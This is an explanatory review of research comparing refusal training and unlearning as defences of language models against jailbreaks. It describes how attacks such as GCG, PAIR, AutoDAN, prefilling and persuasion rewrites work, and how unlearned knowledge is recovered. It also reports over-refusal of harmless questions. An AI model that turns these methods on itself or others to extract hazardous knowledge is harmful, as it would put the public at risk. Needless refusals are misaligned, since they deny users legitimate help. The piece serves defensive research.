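# Whether unlearning resists prompt attacks better than refusal training

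## Refusal training, unlearning and the attacks used to compare them

Large language models learn from text gathered across the internet, a small part of which is dangerous if misused, such as research on making viruses more transmissible or techniques for breaking into computer networks. Developers can filter such material from a model's inputs and outputs. They can also change the model itself after its main training run, by two established methods. Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove chosen knowledge from the model, so that no prompt can retrieve it. Both have to withstand prompt attacks, also called jailbreaks, which try to get blocked content out of a model by changing only its input.

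Researchers disagree about whether unlearning or refusal training better resists prompt attacks. Some argue that unlearning should, almost by definition, because a prompt cannot extract information the model no longer contains. Others have found that unlearned models retain much of the information they were supposed to lose, and that it can be extracted much as it can from refusal-trained models. A third view is that the two methods are not fundamentally different.

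### One question put to three models

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise anthrax. An unprotected model begins to explain, while a refusal-trained model declines, usually with an apology, although its training did not target the knowledge itself. The training added what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test suite for attacks and defences, calls a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies the request as harmful and then refuses to carry it out. An attacker who can disguise the request, or get the model past the point where it would have declined, may therefore still obtain the explanation.

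Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) say that an unlearned model should ideally behave like one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set, which is the data whose knowledge the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data whose knowledge should stay. Such a retrained model would presumably answer the anthrax question as a layman might, vaguely or with confident mistakes, and would have no particular reason to decline. Retraining a large model for every deletion is far too expensive, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model to try to approximate the ideal.

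Unlearning methods do not always come close to the retraining ideal. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report that a model treated with RMU, then the leading method for hazardous knowledge, produces gibberish once it detects a hazardous topic in the prompt. This is neither a refusal nor how a model that had never learned the subject would answer. Li and colleagues themselves aim for something easier to measure than the retraining ideal, namely a low score on questions about the hazard and an unchanged score on general tests. They keep the test questions out of training because the method ought to generalise from a limited sample of hazardous text to the whole domain.

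### How refusal training changes a model

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, $\theta$, to minimize a number called the loss, which each method defines differently. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a hazardous prompt, $y_h$ is a harmful answer and $y_s$ is a safe refusal. $\mathcal D_f$ is the forget set, $\mathcal D_r$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb E$ denotes an average over a set.

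The plainest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate refusals that someone else has written:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}} = -\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)\big] - \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to refuse hazardous prompts, and the second shrinks as it becomes more likely to answer harmless ones helpfully. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, a model can start to over-refuse, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The training sets can be small. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used 100 harmful questions for the first term and 1,000 ordinary multi-turn dialogues for the second.

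The harmful answer $y_h$ does not appear in this loss. Because probabilities sum to one, making a refusal more probable lowers the total probability of all other replies. But a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most of this effect falls on the opening of the reply. The loss does not directly constrain what the model would write if it had already started to comply.

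Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a general way of fitting models to human preferences, does use both answers. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply, here the refusal and the harmful answer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

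Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the frozen copy. Some papers also multiply the whole expression by $1/\beta$, which only rescales it. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\tfrac12\approx0.69$. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the frozen copy and the harmful answer loses it. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model ranks its two answers, and that a version without this weighting can make a model degenerate.

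The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Training can widen that gap mostly by raising the probability of the refusal or mostly by reducing the probability of the harmful answer to almost zero. This is one reason some researchers doubt that DPO counts purely as refusal training. In practice, they usually add a term for the retain set, like the one in SFT.

### How unlearning changes a model

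The oldest idea in unlearning for language models is to run training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training set, so gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)\big]$$

This loss has no lower bound. Cutting an answer's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to 1 in 100, and each further hundredfold cut lowers it by the same amount again. The optimiser therefore keeps changing the weights long after the answer has effectively gone, which damages everything else those weights do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, general performance quickly fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish.

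Their remedy is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is DPO with the preferred answer struck out:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The added 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss from falling below zero and slows training as the answer becomes less likely. The gradient, which determines how each training step moves the weights, equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. At the start, $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent begin in the same direction and at the same speed. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely, and training on that example nearly stops.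 With $\beta=0.05$, the value Łucki and colleagues chose, the multiplier at the same point is still about 0.89. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

When Łucki and colleagues first applied NPO to hazardous knowledge, their models still lost much of their general ability. They therefore added a retain term and trained on the sum

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

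in which the second part does the same work as in SFT. Comparisons that mention NPO for hazardous knowledge without further comment often mean this combined version.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves answers out of it altogether. Li and colleagues, who devised it, work on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and hands on to the next. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, put the idea simply: scramble the activations on hazardous text and leave them alone on everything else. The loss has one term for each half of that:

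$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a stretch of text with $n_x$ tokens, $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the activation at the same place in the frozen original. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two vectors. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction fixed before training, and the constant $c$ scales it. The forget term pushes the activations on every hazardous passage towards a single large, meaningless vector, which the later layers have difficulty using. The retain term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original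 values.

Li and colleagues update only three layers. Their forget set contains biology papers and pages from the code-hosting site GitHub. They used Wikipedia text for the retain set because they found that retain data too close to the hazardous subject let the model relearn it. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model with seven billion weights, RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. A related method, circuit breaking, turns the internal representation of harmful output away from its original direction instead of towards a random vector.

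### Attacks that change only the input

The comparisons repeatedly use six kinds of prompt attack, which differ in what they exploit and how much access the attacker needs to build them. Black-box attackers see only a model's outputs, while white-box attackers can also read or alter its weights and activations.

Hand-written templates require the fewest resources of these attacks. A person writes a framing that disguises a harmful request, and the attacker inserts one request after another into it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues test ten such templates. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model a message, and templates work against refusal training when the model has learned to recognise harmful requests only in their plain form.

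PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to write the attack prompts. As *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes it, this attacker model drafts a prompt, the target replies, and a third model judges whether the reply contains the harmful content. The attacker model then revises its prompt based on that judgment, and the cycle repeats until it succeeds or runs out of tries. PAIR needs only the target's replies, so it works on black-box models.

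AutoDAN also starts from a hand-written attack, but improves it with an evolutionary search. It mutates the text over many rounds and keeps the variants that make a chosen harmful continuation more probable. This requires access to the probabilities the target model assigns to text, so *WildTeaming at Scale* treats AutoDAN as unusable on black-box models.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs still more access, because it uses the target model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap in a string attached to the request. The swaps are meant to raise the probability that the reply opens with compliance, and the resulting strings usually look like nonsense. The search is slow, and Mazeika and colleagues report 20 minutes for one attack on a seven-billion-weight model using a single data-centre graphics processor. Because the result is only text, an attacker can run the search on a model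 whose weights are public and try the string on a hosted one. *HarmBench* includes a transfer version of GCG based on this. Running GCG directly against the protected model requires more access than an ordinary user of a hosted model has, even though the finished attack changes only the prompt.

In prefilling, the attacker writes a compliant opening to the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. This exploits a gap in the SFT loss, which trains the model to open with a refusal but gives it little training on how to continue a reply that has already begun. The attacker needs an interface that lets them start the model's turn. Anyone running an open model can do this, as can users of some APIs, but ordinary chat windows do not allow it.

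Multi-turn attacks spread the attempt over a conversation. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a planner that steers an attacker model, based on Llama-3-8B, at each turn of its conversation with the target. The reward is a judge model's verdict. The attack needs only the target's replies, so it too is possible with black-box access. PAIR also runs for many rounds, but it sends each attempt as a fresh prompt, whereas here the target's context includes the whole conversation so far.

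The literature uses "adaptive" in two senses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply it to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR because all three refine a prompt against the model under attack. In security research, it usually has a stronger meaning, which this section uses: an adaptive attack is redesigned with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Łucki and colleagues modified GCG in this way to address the noise that RMU injects. A standard GCG run against RMU is not adaptive in this sense, even if it runs for many steps.

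### What the scores count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces a response judged harmful. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,b\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply, $b$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Their rule for success is generous. If someone asks for a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, a reply with faulty code still counts, provided the model was clearly trying. They chose the rule on purpose, to separate how safe a model is from how capable it is, though it sits awkwardly with a safeguard whose whole purpose is to make the content wrong.

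The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the classifier used to judge the replies. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic judges on identical outputs from GCG attacks. For one set of 520 replies from Llama-3-8B, one judge gave an ASR of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while the paper's own human labels gave 5.0%. ASRs from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same judge. When one paper tests two safeguards, both results are at least subject to the same judge's errors.

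Accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, by Li and colleagues, measures hazardous knowledge more directly. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25%. The questions are proxies because their writers asked about precursors to the truly dangerous material and closely related topics, to avoid publishing dangerous instructions. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could help, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

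Researchers usually score a multiple-choice question by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, without having it write an answer. This lets Łucki and colleagues detect knowledge even in a model that would refuse to answer if asked in the normal way.

Perplexity on harmful answers is a third measure, and it involves no attack. The researcher takes a harmful answer that some other model has written and calculates how surprising the protected model finds it:

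$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\tfrac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely candidates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.96 for a Mistral 7B model without a defence, 2.12 after SFT on refusals and roughly 10,000 after RMU. Once the model was past the opening of the harmful answer, SFT had evidently left the rest about as easy to produce as before, while RMU had made it much harder. High perplexity shows only that the model has become unlikely to write that particular text, and it may still be able to give the same facts in other words.

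Accuracies under attack need one more step before anyone can compare them, because safeguards differ in how far they lower the score in the first place. The recovered share expresses what the attack won back as a fraction of what the safeguard took away:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}-\text{protected accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{protected accuracy}}$$

Suppose a model scores 65% on the biology questions. One safeguard lowers its score to 30%, and an attack raises it back to 44%, recovering 14 of the 35 lost points, or 40%. A second safeguard lowers the same model's score only to 45%, and the attack raises it to 55%. The attack gains fewer points this time, but it recovers 10 of the 20 lost, or 50%. The second model also ends up with the higher accuracy, so the raw scores are worth reporting alongside the share recovered. *Probing knowledge recovery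 in unlearned models* reports the share recovered by attacks on activations. For example, it finds that one of them recovered 64% of the gap for NPO.

The recovered share becomes unreliable when its denominator, the drop in score from unlearning, is small. By Li and colleagues' figures, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by over 32 points in biology but only about 16 in cybersecurity, so a chance change of one point moves the recovered share by about 3 percentage points in biology and 6 in cybersecurity. For this reason, Łucki and colleagues give their main results for biology alone.

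### The comparison that would settle it

The disputed question is whether refusal training or unlearning better prevents a model from revealing hazardous information under attack. To compare them, one copy of a base model gets refusal training and another gets unlearning, both directed at the same hazardous topic. Each copy then faces the same attack, in which the attacker can change only the prompt.

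Unlearning and refusal training have to be compared on the same base model because models differ in how well they resist attacks. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and found that attack success varied widely between model families but had little relation to size within a family. An unlearned model from one family and a refusal-trained model from another could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to either safeguard.

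Studies comparing refusal training with unlearning most easily fail to match the topics the two methods cover. Commercial refusal training covers every kind of harmful request, from weapons to harassment, while unlearning usually targets one or two domains with thousands of passages on each. Łucki and colleagues matched the topics by focusing their refusal baseline on the same hazardous biology as the unlearned models. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP texts, then used DPO to train Zephyr-7B to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct option. They trained their NPO model on the same hazardous questions. For RMU, they used the developers' released version, which was trained on the raw texts.

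Their attacks, however, mostly go beyond the prompt. Some fine-tune the protected model again, on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazard, and others delete a direction from its activations while it runs. These attacks test whether the knowledge is still in the weights. If ten unrelated examples restore a model's score on hazardous biology, the model must already have had the knowledge, because the examples could not have taught it. Some prompt might therefore reach that knowledge, but the result does not show that such a prompt exists, or that anyone could find it without the weights. Whether a prompt can reach the knowledge matters for hosted models, where the developer keeps the weights and users send text. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning chiefly for this case. It hardly matters for models that anyone can download, since attackers are free to fine-tune them.

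## The case that unlearning resists prompt attacks better

People who expect unlearning to resist prompt attacks better usually argue that refusal training leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place. In the discussion beneath *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, one of its authors describes refusal as an implicit classifier in front of the model. The model refuses prompts it classifies as harmful and answers the rest with everything it knows, so a jailbreak only has to change the classification. Unlearning aims to remove the ability to produce the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the classifier should still get nothing useful.

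Li and colleagues make the same claim about hosted models, arguing that unlearned models lack the knowledge a malicious user would need "even if they are jailbroken". In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that other defences overlook the harmful knowledge still inside the model. They argue that each better attack is then likely to bring it out again, so developers have to keep responding to new attacks indefinitely.

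Zhang, Yang and colleagues also argue that harmful requests vary far more than the answers to them. Attackers can disguise a request for bomb-making instructions as role-play, break it into pieces or attach a string of nonsense to it, but the answers they want contain much the same steps each time. Refusal training has to cope with every version of the request, including ones nobody has invented yet, while unlearning only has to deal with the answers.

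*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) gives some independent support to the idea that refusal training teaches models the wrong thing. It attributes refusal training's poor performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks to superficial shortcuts that models learn. But the same study found that models became much safer when the researchers drew several replies to each prompt and kept the best. It explains this by arguing that the models already have enough safety knowledge, which refusal training fails to bring out consistently. If so, the classifier may be badly trained rather than beatable in principle, and better refusal training could close part of the gap with unlearning.

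### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if harmful answers to differently worded requests share the same content. Developers must also be able to identify the hazardous knowledge, and a limited forget set must represent all of it. Training must then remove that knowledge from the model. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), identifying the target knowledge, removing it beyond recovery and evaluating the effects remain significant technical challenges.

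The case for unlearning depends most on the assumption that training removes the knowledge. If a forget set misses part of a hazard, the developer loses protection for that part. But if training only hides the knowledge, the model still has the capability, and there is no reason in principle to expect unlearning to beat refusal training. This is also the most disputed assumption. Arditi and Chughtai recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed in biology, and 45% in cybersecurity, just by deleting a "junk" direction for each subject from the model's activations. Someone who can only write prompts cannot do that, so it might still be true that no prompt anyone can find will recover the knowledge, but only attacks can test this.

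Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in their unlearned models. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to pick the right option on half of the hazardous questions, and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. But they also concede that, because the method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and in an appendix they show that further fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restores the lost cybersecurity score. Neither result is conclusive, because a linear probe can miss knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated form, and the model may have learned some of the answers afresh from the cybersecurity text.

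The assumption about coverage has better support. While writing the benchmark, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on these as on the public questions before unlearning, and about as badly afterwards, so unlearning affected more than the material in the benchmark. With the method in the paper's first release, the effect also spread too far, cutting Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing, although its accuracy on college biology barely moved (65.3% to 64.6%).

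### Two prompts on Yi-34B

Li and colleagues ran an early test of the claim when they introduced the WMDP benchmark. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question and reworded them so that Yi-34B, an open chat model with 34 billion weights, refused to answer. They removed the four answer options so that the model had to write out an answer, then ran the GCG attack with a 20-token string against the original model and an unlearned copy. The attack got the original to answer both questions in under 50 steps. The unlearned copy was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Because the original model already refused such questions before unlearning, the test compares refusal alone with refusal plus unlearning.

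Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative, and two prompts are too few to show much more. If GCG could break the unlearned model on half of all hazardous questions, it would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. Even with a success rate of 77%, it would fail on both about one time in twenty. In the appendix, Li and colleagues also describe the unlearned model as the product of CUT, the method in the paper's first release, so the transcripts may not come from RMU.

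Gibberish also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since the noise that RMU injects may be enough to defeat GCG's search. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) shows that an enhanced version of GCG recovered much of the missing knowledge from several unlearned models.

### An attack the refusal model had not seen

Lu and colleagues tested many more requests, and they gave the competing model refusal training made for the purpose. They started from Llama-2-7B-chat and 520 harmful requests from a public set called AdvBench. An uncensored model wrote harmful answers to these, and Eraser lowers the probability of those answers by gradient ascent. During training, random text surrounds each request in imitation of a jailbreak, so that the model learns to withhold the answer whatever comes before or after the question. The full loss is

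$$\mathcal L_{\text{Eraser}}=\max\big(0,\ \gamma+\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}\big)+\mathcal L_h+\mathcal L_r$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}$ is the gradient-ascent loss, and Lu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2. Once $\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}$ falls to $-\gamma$, the first term is zero and no longer moves the weights, which avoids the collapse that plain gradient ascent causes. $\mathcal L_h$ keeps the model close to the original on harmless questions about things that the harmful answers mention, such as chemicals and tools. $\mathcal L_r$ keeps its refusals close to the original's, so Eraser trains a model to forget and to refuse at the same time.

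Lu and colleagues built the refusal baseline by attacking the original model with GCG, AutoDAN and AIM, a popular hand-written template, then fine-tuning the model to refuse every prompt that worked. They left a fourth attack, PAP, out of this training. PAP uses a language model to rewrite the request with persuasion techniques. On the three attacks used to train the baseline, the baseline and Eraser both kept attack success below 10%, and neither was consistently ahead. PAP succeeded on 67.3% of requests against the original model, 13.7% against the refusal baseline and 8.8% against Eraser. On 417 new wordings of the same topics, the figures were 77.0%, 18.0% and 8.2%.

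This fits the argument, since the refusal baseline fell behind on the unfamiliar attack. But training on three attacks still cut the success of a fourth by about four-fifths, which is more than one would expect if the model had only memorised the attacks it was trained on. The advantage is also specific to Eraser rather than general to unlearning. An earlier unlearning method, which Lu and colleagues call GAM, was slightly worse than refusal training against PAP and raised AIM's success rate from 19.6% to 30.0%.

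Lu and colleagues also checked where the protection came from. They replaced the harmful answers with random tokens and trained the model to forget those, using gradient ascent alone. AIM's success rate still fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, but average accuracy on seven general tests also fell by about two points. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions less well also follows harmful instructions less well. When they used the full Eraser loss on the random tokens, general ability recovered and AIM's success rate rose back to 19.0%, compared with 0.6% when the same loss was used on real harmful answers. Forgetting harmful text evidently contributed to the defence, but a low attack success rate can also result from damage to the model's general ability, so it means little without a test of that ability.

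The refusal baseline reduced the model's usefulness more than Eraser did. Its average on the general tests fell from 63.6% to 61.3%, while Eraser's was 63.8%. The baseline also refused noticeably more harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as one about the hazards of firearms. Eraser's refusal rate on 150 such questions was less than one point above the original model's.

### A hundred questions and six attacks

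The fullest case for unlearning comes from a paper by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, first posted in July 2024 and much revised in May 2025. The first version, titled *Safe Unlearning*, used only 20 harmful questions for training. The revised version split HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests into 100 for training and 100 for testing. GPT-4o wrote a refusal for each training question, an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B wrote a harmful answer, and the researchers checked both. The training data contained no jailbreak prompts.

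They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in six different ways and attacked each resulting model under six conditions: the plain request, ten hand-written templates, AutoDAN, GCG, PAIR and prefilling. Their own method, Safe Unlearning, minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

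where $\gamma$ is now just a weight. The first term is NPO up to a constant factor, and the other two make up the SFT loss. Setting Safe Unlearning beside SFT therefore shows what the forgetting term adds on the same data. The other terms are necessary too. Without the refusal term, the models met harmful questions with repetitive nonsense. Without the retain term, Llama-3.1's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation with another model as judge, fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

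DPO's results depended heavily on $\beta$, so Zhang and colleagues ran it twice, once with a large value and once with a small one. A smaller $\beta$ ties the model less closely to the frozen copy.

The table gives their attack success rates on the unseen questions, in per cent. The last column shows how often the same model refused questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. The undefended models were fine-tuned only on harmless dialogues, and such fine-tuning can itself weaken a model's safety.

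| Model | Training | Plain | Templates | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No defence | 67 | 74.2 | 94 | 87 | 73 | 92 | 2.8 |
| | SFT | 34 | 27.3 | 77 | 84 | 65 | 85 | 5.6 |
| | DPO, large β | 0 | 7.7 | 19 | 28 | 41 | 0 | 17.6 |
| | DPO, small β | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 24.4 |
| | RMU | 2 | 14.6 | 18 | 23 | 52 | 3 | 2.0 |
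| | Circuit breaking | 0 | 7.4 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 10.0 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 1 | 1.7 | 4 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 4.0 |
| | SFT | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 4.4 |
| | DPO, large β | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 8.8 |
| | DPO, small β | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 35.6 |
| | RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 11.6 |
| | Circuit breaking | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 5.2 |
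| | Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 29.6 |

SFT substantially protected Mistral against the templates but hardly at all against GCG, which still succeeded 84% of the time. Adding the forgetting term cut GCG's success rate to 5% and prefilling's from 85% to zero. The prefilling result is what the losses would lead us to expect, because Safe Unlearning makes the whole harmful answer improbable, while SFT mostly changes the opening.

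Protection carried over well from the training questions to unseen ones. GCG succeeded against Mistral with Safe Unlearning on 2% of the training questions and 5% of the unseen ones, while PAIR succeeded on 17% and 26%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues call this a ripple effect. They found the same contrast with SFT in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, where GCG succeeded 62% to 64% of the time after SFT and 1% to 5% after Safe Unlearning.

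Except for the templates, each attack figure is based on 100 questions, so a score of 5% could easily have been 1% or 10%, and differences of a few points between the unlearning methods mean little. The gap between SFT and the other methods is far too large to be chance, but it is partly due to how weak the SFT was. After training, Mistral still complied with 34% of the unseen plain requests and 25% of the questions it had been trained to refuse. A model that often answers undisguised harmful questions is a poor representative of refusal training, and in later tests such as *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a DPO baseline typically held attack success to around 5% to 10%.

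DPO with a small $\beta$ did at least as well as Safe Unlearning in all twelve comparisons in the table. Zhang and colleagues count it as unlearning because it makes the harmful answers extremely improbable. Readers who reject that classification would credit the best results here to refusal training instead.

### Why forgetting might spread

Zhang and colleagues projected the original Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations onto a two-dimensional map to see why a model trained to forget how to steal would also stop explaining how to build a bomb. Harmful answers clustered together and apart from harmless ones, whatever their subject, so making some of them less likely may also make others less likely. Plain harmful questions also sat close together, which would explain why SFT carries over from one plain question to another. But adding a jailbreak template moved a question into a different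 cluster, away from the region where SFT had taught the model to refuse.

Harmful answers also share steps, such as getting false identity papers, and stock phrases, such as those that introduce a list of steps. Safe Unlearning made these improbable even in answers to unseen questions. The probability of one incriminating word fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004. In a harmless answer about business etiquette, the probability of the usual opening stayed at 0.93.

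The map shows that harmful answers resemble one another, and Zhang and colleagues are rightly cautious about whether this causes the ripple effect. If it does, the explanation fits poorly with the argument for unlearning. Instructions for theft contain little chemistry, so deleting them should leave facts about explosives intact. If a model stops giving both kinds of instructions, it has more plausibly learned to avoid a recognisable type of answer than lost the facts. Zhang and colleagues define harmful knowledge as all the information that goes into a harmful response, down to a particular racist joke, so even a suppressed opening phrase can count as forgotten knowledge. The models kept nearly all the harmless knowledge tested. On 100 harmless questions close to the forgotten material, Llama-3.1 still gave useful answers to 97 and Mistral to 99. This is good for users, but it suggests that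 many of the underlying facts are still in the models.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a method protects better the more thoroughly it suppresses harmful answers, as measured by perplexity. The two versions of DPO on Llama-3.1 support this. With a large $\beta$, perplexity on unseen harmful answers was 2.2 and GCG succeeded 34% of the time, while with a small $\beta$, perplexity was about 855,000 and GCG succeeded 2% of the time. On Mistral, however, PAIR and the templates both succeeded more often against RMU than against large-$\beta$ DPO, even though perplexity was about 4,600 with RMU and 40 with DPO.

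Some researchers who favour unlearning have since concluded that existing methods erase too little. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) report in *JPU* that these methods remain vulnerable to varied jailbreaks, mainly because the attacks activate middle-layer parameters that unlearning did not erase. *JPU* compares its own defence with others, including Eraser and Safe Unlearning.

### Open-ended requests and needless refusals

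PAIR was the most successful attack against RMU, circuit breaking and Safe Unlearning, except on the RMU version of Llama-3.1. When Zhang and colleagues examined the successful attacks, they often found open-ended requests, such as one for a post arguing that people with disabilities burden the economy. A forget set cannot cover every way to write such a post, because there are countless versions and no fixed body of facts behind them, whereas bomb-making has a fairly well-defined set of steps. When they ran GCG against Safe Unlearning on 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a wider benchmark, they found similar failures, including on subtle harms such as bias and on requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. If this explanation is right, unlearning should do best on technical hazards like those in WMDP.

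PAIR may also succeed because its attacker model can reword the harmful request, which GCG and the templates leave largely unchanged. Lu and colleagues found that rewording can make a large difference against CAT, a form of refusal training on artificially perturbed inputs. On AdvBench, AIM, AutoDAN and GCG each succeeded at most 13% of the time, but PAP, which rewrites the request, succeeded 56% of the time. If unlearned models also respond partly to the wording of a request, an attack that rewords it would expose that weakness.

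Resistance to attack often came with more needless refusals. On XSTest, Llama-3.1 refused 4.4% of the harmless questions after SFT, 11.6% after RMU, 29.6% after Safe Unlearning and 35.6% after DPO with a small $\beta$. Refusing three in ten such questions would annoy many users, including doctors and security staff with good reason to ask them. But unlearning does not always cause this many refusals. Circuit breaking kept the success rate of every attack on Llama-3.1 to 7% or less while refusing only 5.2% of the XSTest questions. The refusal counts may make circuit breaking and RMU look somewhat better than they are, because both are prone to answer with nonsense, which is no more use to an innocent user than a refusal. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding harmless questions like these to the training data can reduce over-refusal substantially, as earlier work on circuit breaking had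 shown.

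## The case that unlearning is no more robust than refusal

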